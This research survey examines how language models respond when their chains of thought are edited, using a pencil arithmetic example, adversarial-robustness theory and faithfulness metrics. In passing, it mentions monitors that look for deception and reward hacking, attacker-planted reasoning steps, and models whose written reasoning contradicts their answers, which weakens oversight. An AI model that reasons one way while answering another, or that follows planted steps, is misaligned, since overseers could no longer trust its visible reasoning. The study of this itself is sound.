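# Which changes to its own reasoning a language model should ignore and which it should heed

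## The question, the terms and a worked example

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text already there. Given a problem, most current models write intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model usually restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail.

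A model's answer comes after its chain of thought and depends on it to some degree, so rewriting the chain before the answer appears may change the answer. Rewording should make no difference, but changing a number in the problem should. Other cases are hard because two reasonable requirements conflict. The answer should depend on the reasoning the model wrote, yet a mistake in that reasoning should not change the answer.

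This matters in practice because people read chains of thought to oversee models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives examples of what a human or automated reader may look for, such as deception, reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test), biased reasoning, or whether the model used a particular hint. Readers can still miss problems when they have the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a jury of three models that unanimously accepted a security analysis that human reviewers found technically wrong, even though the jury had the program code, the reasoning and a reference answer.

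Models also no longer write all of their own reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) lists outside sources of wrong steps: tool output, a retrieved document, a subordinate agent's work, a manual correction, and text that an attacker has planted.

### How an experimenter edits a chain of thought

The output of a reasoning model has a fixed layout. One marker opens the reasoning, another closes it, and the answer follows. If the experimenter controls the software that runs the model, they can place text of their own after the opening marker and let the model carry on from there, which researchers call prefilling. Editing a chain that the model has already written usually goes like this:

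1. Run the model on a question and keep the chain of thought, normally only if the answer was right.
2. Split the chain into steps and pick one.
3. Alter that step and delete everything after it.
4. Give the model the question and the shortened, altered chain, and let it continue to an answer.

Deleting the later steps prevents the model from copying the original result, which would otherwise still appear below the altered line. Jia and Mu also avoid asking for the answer in a separate turn, because a new turn encourages the model to solve the problem again from scratch. The model can still do that under their procedure, since the question remains visible.

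Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, follow this procedure closely. They split each chain at its blank lines, intervene at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of its length, and have the model that wrote the chain resume it. They sample eight continuations from each altered chain, and under their main criterion a model withstands the edit if at least five of the eight reach the correct answer. They use several continuations because models normally pick tokens partly at random, so an answer can change between two runs even without an edit.

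Other studies depart from the recipe. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts an arithmetic slip at the very start of the reasoning, so the model continues from text it never produced. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts a whole flawed argument there. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) corrupts the first steps of a reference solution to a school maths problem and has the model finish the solution. The model's score is its accuracy after the corrupted steps divided by its accuracy after the correct ones, so a score near 1 means the corruption did little harm.

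Edits need careful wording. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes asking GPT-5 for the smallest changes, such as negations and word swaps, that make a chain of thought imply a wrong conclusion. GPT-5 was forbidden to state that conclusion, so that the model under test had a chance to recover. An edit can also be mislabelled. In one of von Recum and colleagues' example problems, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a number that is 12 less than 9N. Their example of an incorrect continuation is the statement that the new number equals 500 + N and is 12 less than 9N. That statement is true (N is 64), and a model would be right to build on it. One example is weak evidence about the other edits in the study, but it shows that an experimenter's label can be wrong.

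Nearly all prefilling experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers of closed models block this sort of editing. According to Anthropic, a customer sees at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, and the customer's software must send back an encrypted copy of the full text unchanged. When Han and colleagues passed edited reasoning to closed models as part of an ordinary conversation, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

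### The pencil problem

A class has 20 pencils. It loses 8 and then buys 2 boxes of 5. How many pencils does it have now? A model might write, "20 − 8 = 12, so 12 are left. 2 × 5 = 10, so 10 are new. 12 + 10 = 22." If L is the number lost, the answer is 20 − L + 10, or 30 − L.

An *edit* is a deliberate change that an experimenter or a third party makes to the question or the chain of thought. *Invariance* means the answer stays the same after an edit, and *sensitivity* means it changes. Either can be the right or the wrong response.

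Three edits to this chain look harmless. The experimenter can reword a step ("take 8 from 20 and 12 remain"). They can swap the subtraction and the multiplication, because neither uses the other's result. The final addition needs both results, so it has to stay last. They can also add that the pencils are blue. The answer should remain 22 after each edit, and the model doesn't need to comment on the change.

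If the question itself now says that the class loses 6, the model starts again, finds 14 left, and should answer 24. Sensitivity alone is too weak a requirement, because an answer of 25 would also be a change. In a second case, the question still says 8, and the experimenter alters only the chain of thought, which now reads "the class loses 6, so 20 − 6 = 14 left". Both are cases of a *corrupted premise*, a given fact that somebody has changed, either in the question or only in the chain of thought. The location of the change matters because a 6 that appears only in the chain of thought conflicts with the question the model has to answer.

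An experimenter can also leave the facts alone and insert a slip, "20 − 8 = 14 left". Three outcomes then have names:

- *Error propagation*: the model builds on the inserted error and answers wrongly, here with 14 + 10 = 24.
- *Visible repair*: the model points out the error in writing, corrects it, and goes on to 22.
- *Silent bypass*: the model reaches 22 without mentioning the error.

A model can also make an unrelated error and answer, say, 19, which is none of these. In silent bypass, the written reasoning can contradict the final answer. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, the inserted error is 3 + 4 = 6. The reasoning carries it through to a conclusion of $20, but the final answer is $18, which is correct. Silent bypass can also be hard to distinguish from visible repair. If the model writes "12 + 10 = 22" directly after "14 left", it has returned to the right number without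 mentioning the wrong one. Jia and Mu instructed their automated judge to count such cases as corrections, but their human annotators counted them as bypass, which is consistent with the definition above.

The last edit, by contrast, corrects a mistake. Suppose the model itself wrote "20 − 8 = 14" and was on course to answer 24, and the experimenter changes the 14 to 12. The model should follow the edit and answer 22.

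| Edit | What the text reads afterwards | Answer wanted | Written response wanted | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | "Take 8 from 20 and 12 remain" | 22 | None | No |
| Swap the independent steps | Boxes first, loss second | 22 | None | No |
| Add an irrelevant fact | "The pencils are blue" | 22 | None | No |
| Change the loss in the question | Question: "loses 6" | 24 | New reasoning that uses 6 and finds 14 left | No |
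| Change the loss only in the chain of thought | "Loses 6, so 20 − 6 = 14 left" | 22, or 24 if the editor had authority to change the fact | Point out that the question gives 8 | **Yes** |
| Insert a slip | "20 − 8 = 14 left" | 22, though a test of reliance looks for 24 | Point out the slip and correct it | **Yes** |
| Correct the model's own slip | "20 − 8 = 12 left", where the model had 14 | 22 | Continue from 12 | No |

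The step "14 left" is correct when 6 appears in the question, but wrong when 6 appears only in the chain of thought, and also wrong after the slip. The next line, 14 + 10 = 24, is correct arithmetic in all three cases. So a model can't tell from the wording of a step alone whether to heed it.

The two wrong cases also call for different checks. A model could reject "20 − 8 = 14" by checking the arithmetic alone. "20 − 6 = 14" is true, so the model has to compare it with the question to find the mistake. Published experiments use similar names for both kinds of error. Aravindan and Kejriwal give 9 × 4 = 15 as an example of a maths error. Jia and Mu's example of an arithmetic change turns "buys 3 more apples" into "buys 7 more" and then adds up correctly, which makes it a corrupted premise.

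### Why two rows are in dispute

*Reliance* means that the answer depends causally on the written chain of thought, and researchers show it by editing the chain. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, makes reliance a requirement. If replacing an assertion with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the assertion is irrelevant and does not belong in the justification. By that standard, if a model continues from "14 left" and still answers 22, the line is irrelevant, even though 22 is the correct answer.

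Reliance is narrower than faithfulness. A *faithful* chain of thought reflects what produced the answer, but Han and colleagues note that no consensus definition exists, and the working definitions differ a good deal:

- Barez and colleagues require the steps to be procedurally correct as well as true to the model's decision process.
- Han and colleagues judge by text alone. The reasoning and the answer must take the same position, or the model must say why it departs from it, and inserted reasoning for a different answer must shift the model's reasoning or its answer.
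- Li and colleagues look inside the model. Its internal activations must encode the content of a step, and that encoding must contribute causally to the output.
- *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the question to influence the answer through the chain of thought, with no shortcut around it.

A chain could pass one of these tests and fail another, so readers learn little from the word "faithful" unless they know which test was used.

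The changed loss is disputed for another reason, which is who made the change. A *mediator* is an intermediate product, such as a chain of thought or a checklist, through which the question is supposed to affect the answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) study mediators that people may want to overwrite, as when a teacher adjusts an entry in a grading rubric and expects the grade to follow. Their tasks use a fixed rule to compute the decision from the mediator, so every edit has exactly one correct consequence. Some of their edits correct a mediator the model got wrong, and others alter one it got right. They want the answer to follow the edit in both cases. By this standard, a model given "loses 6" in the pencil chain should answer 24.

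That demand is right if the teacher has since found two of the lost pencils and typed in the 6 herself, but wrong if the 6 came from a garbled document. The two cases differ in the step's *provenance*, meaning its source, which could be the model, a tool, a user, an authorised editor or an attacker. The slip is wrong even if someone with authority typed it, because 20 − 8 is 12.

Models seem to be poor at telling from the text alone where a piece of reasoning came from. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the chains of thought given to four open-weight models and asked the models whether each chain had been altered. The models did no better than chance unless they were warned that edits were possible. Even with the warning they did only modestly better, often not by a significant margin, including when the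 edit had removed the second half of the reasoning. They were about as good at detecting edits to other models' chains as to their own.

Napa and colleagues also told the models what kind of edit had occurred and asked where it was. On multiple-choice questions, the models located an inserted irrelevant step between 42.5 and 89.5 percent of the time, but they found a paraphrased or missing step in only a few percent of cases. The line "20 − 6 = 14" is relevant to the pencil problem, so it would probably not stand out as an irrelevant step might. To decide whether to heed it, a model can use the question, the arithmetic, and any label the surrounding software attaches to the text.

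## Can harmless changes be defined in advance?

In the pencil problem, anyone can confirm that a reworded step is harmless by solving the problem again and getting 22. Experimenters with thousands of problems, and developers who want to train a model to ignore harmless edits, would like a rule for identifying those edits without solving every problem twice. Researchers who study image classifiers needed such a rule earlier, and much of the theory comes from them.

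### The oracle and the distance

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model answer wrongly. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) analyses such inputs with two functions. The *oracle*, O, gives the true label O(x) of an input x. For a picture of a digit, this is the digit people see. The *distance* measures how much an edit altered the input, for instance by the largest change to any one pixel. If f(x) is the model's label, the model is wrong whenever f(x) ≠ O(x).

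Nobody can consult the oracle about every possible edit, so researchers usually take a shortcut. They fix a radius ε, assume that every input within ε of x has the same true label as x, and train the model to give one label throughout that region. Starting from an input x that the model labels correctly, two things can go wrong within the radius:

- In a *sensitivity-based adversarial example*, the model changes its label although the true label is the same.
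- In an *invariance-based adversarial example*, the true label changes and the model keeps the old one.

The assumption behind the shortcut is false for common distances. If it were true, no invariance-based example could exist inside the radius. Let ε\* be the size of the smallest edit to x that changes the true label, and suppose that some harmless edit to x is larger than ε\*. If the trainer picks a radius below ε\*, the training goal does not cover the large harmless edit, so the model may still react to it. A radius above ε\* includes an edit that changes the true label, and a model that meets the training goal must get the edited input wrong.

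A model can therefore still be oversensitive if the radius is small, and is forced into false invariance if it is large. So a single radius is a bad definition of "harmless" whenever the distance doesn't match the oracle's labels. This doesn't prove that every model has to trade one fault for the other, since a perfect classifier would have neither.

Could somebody find a better distance? Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every input that shares x's true label is closer to x than any input with a different label. They prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof goes in both directions:

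1. Suppose you have an aligned distance. Take one labelled example of each class, so ten pictures for ten digits. Given a new picture, find the nearest of the ten. By the definition of alignment, the example with the right label is nearer than the other nine, so its label is always correct.
2. Suppose you have a perfect classifier. Set the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned.

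So anyone who could define harmless edits perfectly by distance would already have solved the task. The lemma does not rule out a distance that works for most inputs, which is what people use in practice.

### A certified model that people disagree with

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which models had become robust within large radii. One model, from Zhang and colleagues, was mathematically certified to keep the correct label for at least 87 percent of the test pictures however an attacker altered them, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

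The automated attack took a test picture, searched for a picture of another digit that resembled it after a small shift or rotation, and moved the pixels towards that digit as far as the radius allowed. One author also made examples by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people labelled the results. At radius 0.4, people agreed on a new digit for 37 percent of the automated examples and 88 percent of the handmade ones. The certified model's labels matched people's for 60 percent of the automated examples (the paper's detailed results give 63 percent) and 12 percent of the handmade ones.

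The certificate is mathematically correct, but it counts the old label as the right answer after every edit. The figure for automated examples also makes the model look better than it is. Most of those attacks did not change what people saw, so a model that never changed its label would score about 63 percent.

An undefended network agreed with people on 51 percent of the automated examples that changed people's labels, while Binary-ABS, one of the models most robust in the usual sense, agreed on 8 percent. Agreement fell as the training radius grew, and even models that Tramèr and colleagues trained with radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network. The radius argument alone doesn't explain that last result, because such small edits rarely turn one digit into another. The excess invariance seems to extend beyond the radius used in training.

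They attribute this to cues in the datasets that are too robust. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small edits hardly change it. Brightness has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but the pictures are so uniform that a model can rely on it and still score well. Training for robustness favours such cues. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, though models trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended model.

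### Invariance without robustness training

Models can be too invariant even if nobody has trained them to resist edits. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built an image classifier that also runs backwards. It turns a picture into a long list of numbers and uses only part of the list to score 1,000 classes. They combined the class scores of one picture with the unused numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

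Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a model for predicting the label but not for using further evidence once one cue is enough. To test this, they added a pixel to pictures of digits, with its position revealing the digit, and removed it at test time. Their network made no errors in training, but its error rate was 57 percent once the pixel was gone. When they added a penalty for leaving information about the label in the ignored numbers, the error rate fell to 35 percent. A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), found that training classifiers for robustness within a radius made them more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues later developed this result.

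### Attempts to escape the tradeoff

Part of the trouble is that one radius has to serve every input. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, instead give each input its own region, which contains all the points closer to it than to any data point with a different label. They prove that a classifier can be constant across each region without losing any accuracy on the data, which avoids the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy there. They also prove that nearest-neighbour methods approach this ideal as data accumulate. But an input unlike anything in the data takes the label of its nearest neighbour, so the choice of distance still determines which label counts as correct there. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) also sets the radius separately for each input, using an ideal predictor that nobody can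 compute directly from data.

Another approach keeps a large radius and sorts the edits inside it. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) use one training loss for edits that preserve the label and another for edits that may change it. They have no oracle to sort the edits, so they use a learned measure of visual similarity and the model's own predictions. Their method beat earlier ones at a radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They treat edits within the usual radius of 8/255 as too small to change the true label.

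Later evidence counts against that assumption. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 altered pictures that fooled its best model at a perturbation size of 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the pictures and found 727 invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now clearly showed something else. The panel was small, but removing the invalid pictures raised the model's score from 73.7 to 79.5 percent. The study estimates that people would score about 90 percent on the whole benchmark.

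The most direct response is to train on both kinds of adversarial example together. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) did this with MNIST digits in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. The table shows the share of pictures each model labelled correctly.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Sensitivity-based examples | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
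| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| On sensitivity-based examples only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| On both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Joint training gives up some of each kind of robustness but avoids the worst result on either, though each robustness figure rests on only 100 pictures. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary model on invariance-based examples labelled by an algorithm, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9 percent. With labels from ten human participants, it was 95 percent. The method therefore works only because people labelled 500 pictures.

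### Naming the factor that should not matter

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define harmless changes without measuring distance. They name a factor Z that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre when a model predicts a review's star rating from its text. X(z) is the text that would have existed if the genre had been z and all else had been the same. They call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to Z if changing Z never changes its output, so that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values z and z′, except in cases with probability zero. An edit can be any size, as long as it changes only Z and what follows from Z.

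A trainer usually can't enforce the definition directly, because nobody sees the same review written about two genres. Veitch and colleagues instead derive a statistical pattern that every invariant predictor must show in ordinary data, and they penalise the model for departing from it. Which pattern they use depends on the causal structure of the data.

The first case is predicting star ratings from reviews, where the reviewer's opinion causes the text. If fans of romantic comedies are generous with stars, an accurate predictor will give romantic comedies higher ratings on average, and a penalty on that difference would penalize accurate predictions. The trainer should instead compare only reviews with the same true rating, among which the predictions should not vary with genre.

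Now suppose the model predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, and Z is how positive the review sounds. Here the text causes the label, since people vote after reading. Suppose also that book reviews tend to be more cheerful and that book buyers vote more readily. In this case predictions should be unrelated to cheerfulness across all reviews. Comparing only reviews with equal votes would be a mistake. A cheerful book review needs less quality to collect its votes, so within such a group cheerfulness and low quality go together, and the penalty would push the model to ignore quality. (If the link between cheerfulness and votes came from the way somebody selected the data, comparing reviews with equal votes could be right here too.)

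Veitch and colleagues tried both penalties on BERT, an early language model. In one test, using data where the label causes the text, they marked the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. Changing the signal flipped 1.4 percent of predictions with the right penalty and at best 2.8 percent with the wrong one. Strong versions of the wrong penalty also reduced accuracy. On real product reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

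A maths problem is like the helpfulness votes, since the text determines the answer. But Veitch and colleagues write that it isn't obvious how to extend their method to question answering. A more fundamental problem is that a predictor can show the statistical pattern without meeting the definition. Suppose a predictor flips a hidden coin, then outputs Z on heads and the opposite of Z on tails. Its output is statistically unrelated to Z, yet if the coin flip stays the same, changing Z always changes the output. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove more generally, in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, that passing such statistical tests puts no lower limit on how often a prediction stays the same when Z changes.

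They also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only inputs that Z does not affect. If Z affects every input, the predictor must always give the same output. It is then invariant but useless, like a model that answers 22 to every question. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) notes the same weakness in its own tests, which a model could pass by writing generic, template-like replies.

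"Almost all" leaves out models in which the effects of Z cancel exactly. In one of Fawkes and Evans's examples, Z adds either 0 or 2 to a number, which doesn't affect a function that checks only whether the number is odd or even. Such cases are vanishingly rare among all possible causal models, but they are common in language. Writing "eight" instead of "8" changes the text, but the change has no further effect on a reader who converts both to the same number. The theorem is therefore probably less discouraging for text than it sounds.

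### Lists of harmless edits to text

For text, researchers usually replace the distance with a list of edits that are supposed to preserve meaning. The pencil question shows the problem with measuring distance by the number of changed words. Changing "loses 8" to "finds 8" alters one word and moves the answer from 22 to 38. The answer stays at 22 if the whole question is rewritten as "Eight of the twenty pencils in a classroom have gone missing, and two new packs, with five in each, have arrived. What is the total today?", although this changes more than twenty words. Any limit high enough to allow the harmless rewrite would therefore also allow the harmful edit.

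The lemma also applies here. For every number there is a trivial problem with that answer, such as "What is 22 + 0?". An aligned distance would place the pencil question nearer to that problem than to any other of the same kind, such as "What is 24 + 0?". Anyone with such a distance could solve any numerical word problem by finding the trivial problem nearest to it.

A list of approved edits also fails because the same edit can be harmless for one question and harmful for another. Swapping the purchase and the loss leaves the final count at 22. But if the question asked for the smallest number of pencils the class ever had, the original order would give 12 and the swapped order would give 20.

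Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the tradeoff in text. Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A synonym attack replaces words with synonyms from a list and succeeds if the model's answer changes. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the answer stays the same. After BERT was trained with random synonym swaps, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36 to 11 percent, but that of antonym attacks rose from 56 to 63 percent. For RoBERTa, a related model, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56 to 67 percent.

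The size of the tradeoff varies, though. A different form of adversarial training in the same study cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT to 22 percent and barely changed the rate for antonym attacks. When Chen and colleagues inserted or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found a tradeoff on one task and no significant one on another. Their own method trains the model to represent a sentence close to its synonym version and far from its antonym version. It lowered the success rate on BERT to 34 percent for antonym attacks and 26 percent for synonym attacks. Both rates are lower than after ordinary training, but synonym attacks still succeed more than twice as often as after training on synonym swaps alone.

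All these numbers depend on the lists being right, and Chen and colleagues give examples where the lists are wrong. "Race" and "competition" can be synonyms, but not in "the whole race of human kind". A sentence that proposes going out to have fun still proposes going out after "great weather" is changed to "bad weather".

A more recent definition, from *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), calls edits semantics-preserving if they leave the probabilities of the text's possible interpretations about the same. This handles ambiguity better than a list does. If the class "orders" two boxes where it used to "buy" them, some readers will count the new pencils and answer 22, while others will assume the boxes haven't arrived and answer 12. But to apply the definition, an experimenter must already know how readers would interpret both versions, so it still requires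 an oracle. The choice of edits also affects the results. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a model that withstands word substitutions may still fail on paraphrases, and robustness to small edits may not hold for larger ones.

Harmless changes can be defined more precisely for maths problems than with a general list, because the parts of a maths problem have known roles. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, separate a problem's wording from its numbers and operations. The numbers and operations should affect the answer, but the wording should have no effect of its own. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which presents the same framework, describes sensitivity as "correct responsiveness" to changes in the problem. Stolfo and colleagues found that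 the largest GPT-3 models were much better than the other GPT variants on robustness and sensitivity together, so the two can improve together. Somebody still has to decide which words convey an operation. In the pencil problem, "loses" is part of the wording, but it is also the only sign that the 8 should be subtracted.

### Where a program can supply the right answer

A program can be the oracle if the experimenter writes the problem from a formula. In the pencil problem, with L pencils lost, the answer is 30 − L. The experimenter can put any number in place of L, let the program compute the answer, and require the model to match it. They can also write twenty different wordings for the same formula and require the same answer each time. This method doesn't use a measure of distance. The lemma is no obstacle, since the perfect solver it requires already exists as a line of code, which the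 model can't access. A person still has to check that each wording expresses the formula. For example, if a wording uses "finds" instead of "loses", the formula must be 30 + L.

Software tests offer a similar check. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a site that supplies a test suite for each one, and changed single pivotal words, such as "max" to "min". They had six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write programs for the edited problems, then ran those programs against the tests for the original problems. A program that still passed had solved the old task. Only 54 percent of programs stopped passing, which they count as adapting to the edit.

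The true rate of correct adaptation is probably lower. A program that fails the old tests doesn't solve the old problem, but it may not solve the new one either, and roughly 8 to 15 percent of programs failed before any edit. Many prompts also kept a function name that described the old task, which contradicted the edit. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral word, fewer programs passed the old tests. An experimenter needs a second test suite for the edited problem to know whether a model handled the edit correctly.

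Even in this setting, it can be unclear which edits are harmless. Ismailov and Asanova also deleted words step by step, and when they kept the function name, the models still passed in about 85 percent of cases with 90 percent of the text gone. The paper describes these deletions in one place as harmless noise and in another as a change after which the models should fail.

A proof checker is stricter because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. An experimenter can therefore establish that two formal statements are equivalent by proving each from the other. If nobody finds a proof, the statements may or may not be equivalent. The checker works only on formal statements, so a person or another model must still confirm that they match the English.

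The same tools work for some edits to a chain of thought. A calculator catches the arithmetic error in the pencil chain but not the change to the number lost, because the arithmetic there is correct. For that change, a program that takes the number lost from the question will return 22, and one that takes it from the chain of thought will return 24. Somebody has to decide whether the answer should follow the question or the chain of thought before either program can serve as the oracle.

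## When following the reasoning and answering correctly conflict

Let Q be the answer that follows from the question, and R the answer that follows from the chain of thought if you accept every line in it. Correctness requires the model to answer Q, and strict reliance requires it to answer R. After the slip "20 − 8 = 14", Q is 22 and R is 24, so a model judged only by its answer must fail at least one of these requirements.

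A weaker form of reliance doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose we require only that the answer change when somebody contradicts a step. The model correctly answered 22 before the edit, so it now has to give a wrong answer. Even 25 would meet the requirement, although it follows from neither the question nor the chain.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) uses this weaker form as its definition of faithfulness. The score is φ = 1 − S(a, a\*), where S measures the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the answer before the edit (a) and the answer after it (a\*). If a strong contradiction barely changes the answer, the score is close to 0 and the case counts as a violation. In one case, Khanzadeh forced an agent to start from a premise that denied human-caused climate change, and the agent still gave nearly its original answer. Khanzadeh notes that agents often identify the contradiction in the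 next step and recover, and describes this as good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness.

Jia and Mu describe the problem this creates for monitoring. They say the model ignores its written reasoning on easy tasks, so the text carries no signal, while on hard tasks it follows wrong steps and the errors spread before a monitor can intervene. This account omits cases where the model corrects an error in its written reasoning, so that a monitor can read about the error and the answer is still right. The claim that the text carries no signal is also too strong, because a model that overrides one false line may still depend on the others.

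### Where one answer meets both demands

A model can both follow its reasoning and answer correctly whenever Q = R. This includes cases where a step is reworded, independent steps are swapped, or the question is changed so that the model writes a new chain. But these cases reveal little about how much the model relies on its chain, since a model that ignored its chain completely would also answer 22 after a rewording.

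Some edits can show whether a model relies on its written reasoning without requiring it to give a wrong answer. If an experimenter corrects a mistake in the model's reasoning and its answer changes from 24 to the correct 22, the answer depended on that line. This only works on problems the model gets wrong. The experimenter can also use a question with several right answers. For example, a model asked for a prime number between 10 and 20 might settle on 13 in its chain of thought. If the experimenter changes that to 17, the model can follow the edit and still answer correctly.

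Jia and Mu distinguish between whether a model needs its chain of thought and whether a wrong chain constrains what comes next. Removing steps tests the first, and the errors they insert test the second. A model might need to write out the steps to solve a long problem, yet still catch a wrong number in them. Answering correctly therefore conflicts only with following wrong steps, not with needing the chain.

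### Three conditions on the flow of information

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* divides its requirement into three conditions, stated in terms of the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A).

- *Sufficiency*: H(A|C) is low. H is entropy, so this is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the chain.
- *Completeness*: I(P;A|C) is close to zero. This is the information about the answer that the prompt still adds once the chain is known.
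- *Necessity*: A depends causally on C, so altering the chain changes the answer.

A model that satisfies completeness cannot go back to the question when it answers. Suppose two versions of the pencil problem are equally common, one in which the class loses 8 pencils and one in which it loses 6. An experimenter gives the model the same chain for both, "The class loses 6, so 14 are left". The right answer is 22 for the first version and 24 for the second.

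| What the model does | H(A\|C) | I(P;A\|C) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the 6 | 0 bits | 0 bits | Half |
| Checks the question but writes nothing about it | 1 bit | 1 bit | All |
| Checks the question and writes any correction into the chain | 0 bits | 0 bits | All |

A model that silently checks its chain against the question can give two different answers after identical chains because the questions differ. A model that writes "the question says 8, so 12 are left" also rechecks the question, but the information reaches the answer through the chain. Completeness therefore allows a model to correct a corrupted premise if it writes the correction in the chain.

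An arithmetic slip such as "20 − 8 = 14" is different because the line still contains the 20 and the 8, so the model can recalculate from the chain alone. Silently bypassing the slip can therefore satisfy completeness, even though the false line stays uncorrected in the text.

Necessity does not specify which changes to the reasoning must change the answer. If every change must alter the answer, then even rewording must, which is absurd. If every false step must alter it, necessity again conflicts with answering correctly. If only some changes need to alter it, a model that repairs errors can satisfy the condition, because its answer may still depend on the line containing the repair.

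The paper describes the three conditions as logically independent, but sufficiency implies completeness when both are defined over the same probabilities. The prompt can't remove more uncertainty about the answer than the chain leaves, so I(P;A|C) can't exceed H(A|C). If the chain fully determines the answer, both quantities are zero. Completeness doesn't imply sufficiency, since a model that answers at random satisfies completeness without sufficiency.

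Both quantities are also averages, so they can hide rare events. Suppose the number in the question is 6 for 99 percent of the questions paired with the "loses 6" chain. Silently repairing the other 1 percent would add only about 0.08 bits, but an experiment that inserts errors would test exactly those cases.

The measurements are indirect. For sufficiency, a separate reference model estimates how uncertain the answer is, given the chain. For completeness, the researchers either block the answer's access to the prompt and measure how much the answer probabilities change, or calculate how much of the answer's sensitivity to small changes comes from the prompt. They measure necessity in the same two ways, applied to the chain instead of the prompt.

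They checked the measures on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The entropy and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as expected, but blocking access to the chain ranked the two models the wrong way round on necessity. The comparison involves only two models, so it is a weak check. The sensitivity measure also doesn't require the model to follow an inserted error, which makes it easier to reconcile with correctness than an editing test. (The paper goes on to train models with this framework.)

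### A score that marks visible repair as unfaithful

Han and colleagues define faithfulness for RFEval in terms of a text's *stance*, S, which is the answer the text supports. They run each model twice. The ordinary run produces reasoning r and an answer a. In the second run, they insert flawed reasoning r′, and the model then writes further reasoning r_new and an answer a′. Either run may also contain an explanation between the reasoning and the answer.

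*Stance consistency*, written χ, equals 1 if each part of the output either has the same stance as the previous part or explicitly identifies what was wrong with it. *Causal influence*, written κ, equals 1 if S(r_new) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a). A model is faithful on an item only if χ = 1 for both runs and κ = 1. Han and colleagues exclude items where r′ supports the same answer as r, because an unchanged answer would then be uninformative.

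Suppose the model first reasons its way to 22 and answers 22, and the inserted reasoning points to 24. The possible results are:

| What the model does next | Stance of new reasoning | Final answer | χ in second run | κ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the error | 24 | 24 | 1 | 1 | Faithful |
| Returns to 22 without comment | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 | Unfaithful |
| Names the error in its reasoning and returns to 22 | 22 | 22 | 1 | 0 | Unfaithful |
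| Reasons to 24, then names the error in its explanation | 24 | 22 | 1 | 1 | Faithful |

Naming the error satisfies χ but does not affect κ. A model is therefore scored as unfaithful if it catches the mistake immediately but as faithful if it catches it only after finishing its reasoning, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the later correction.

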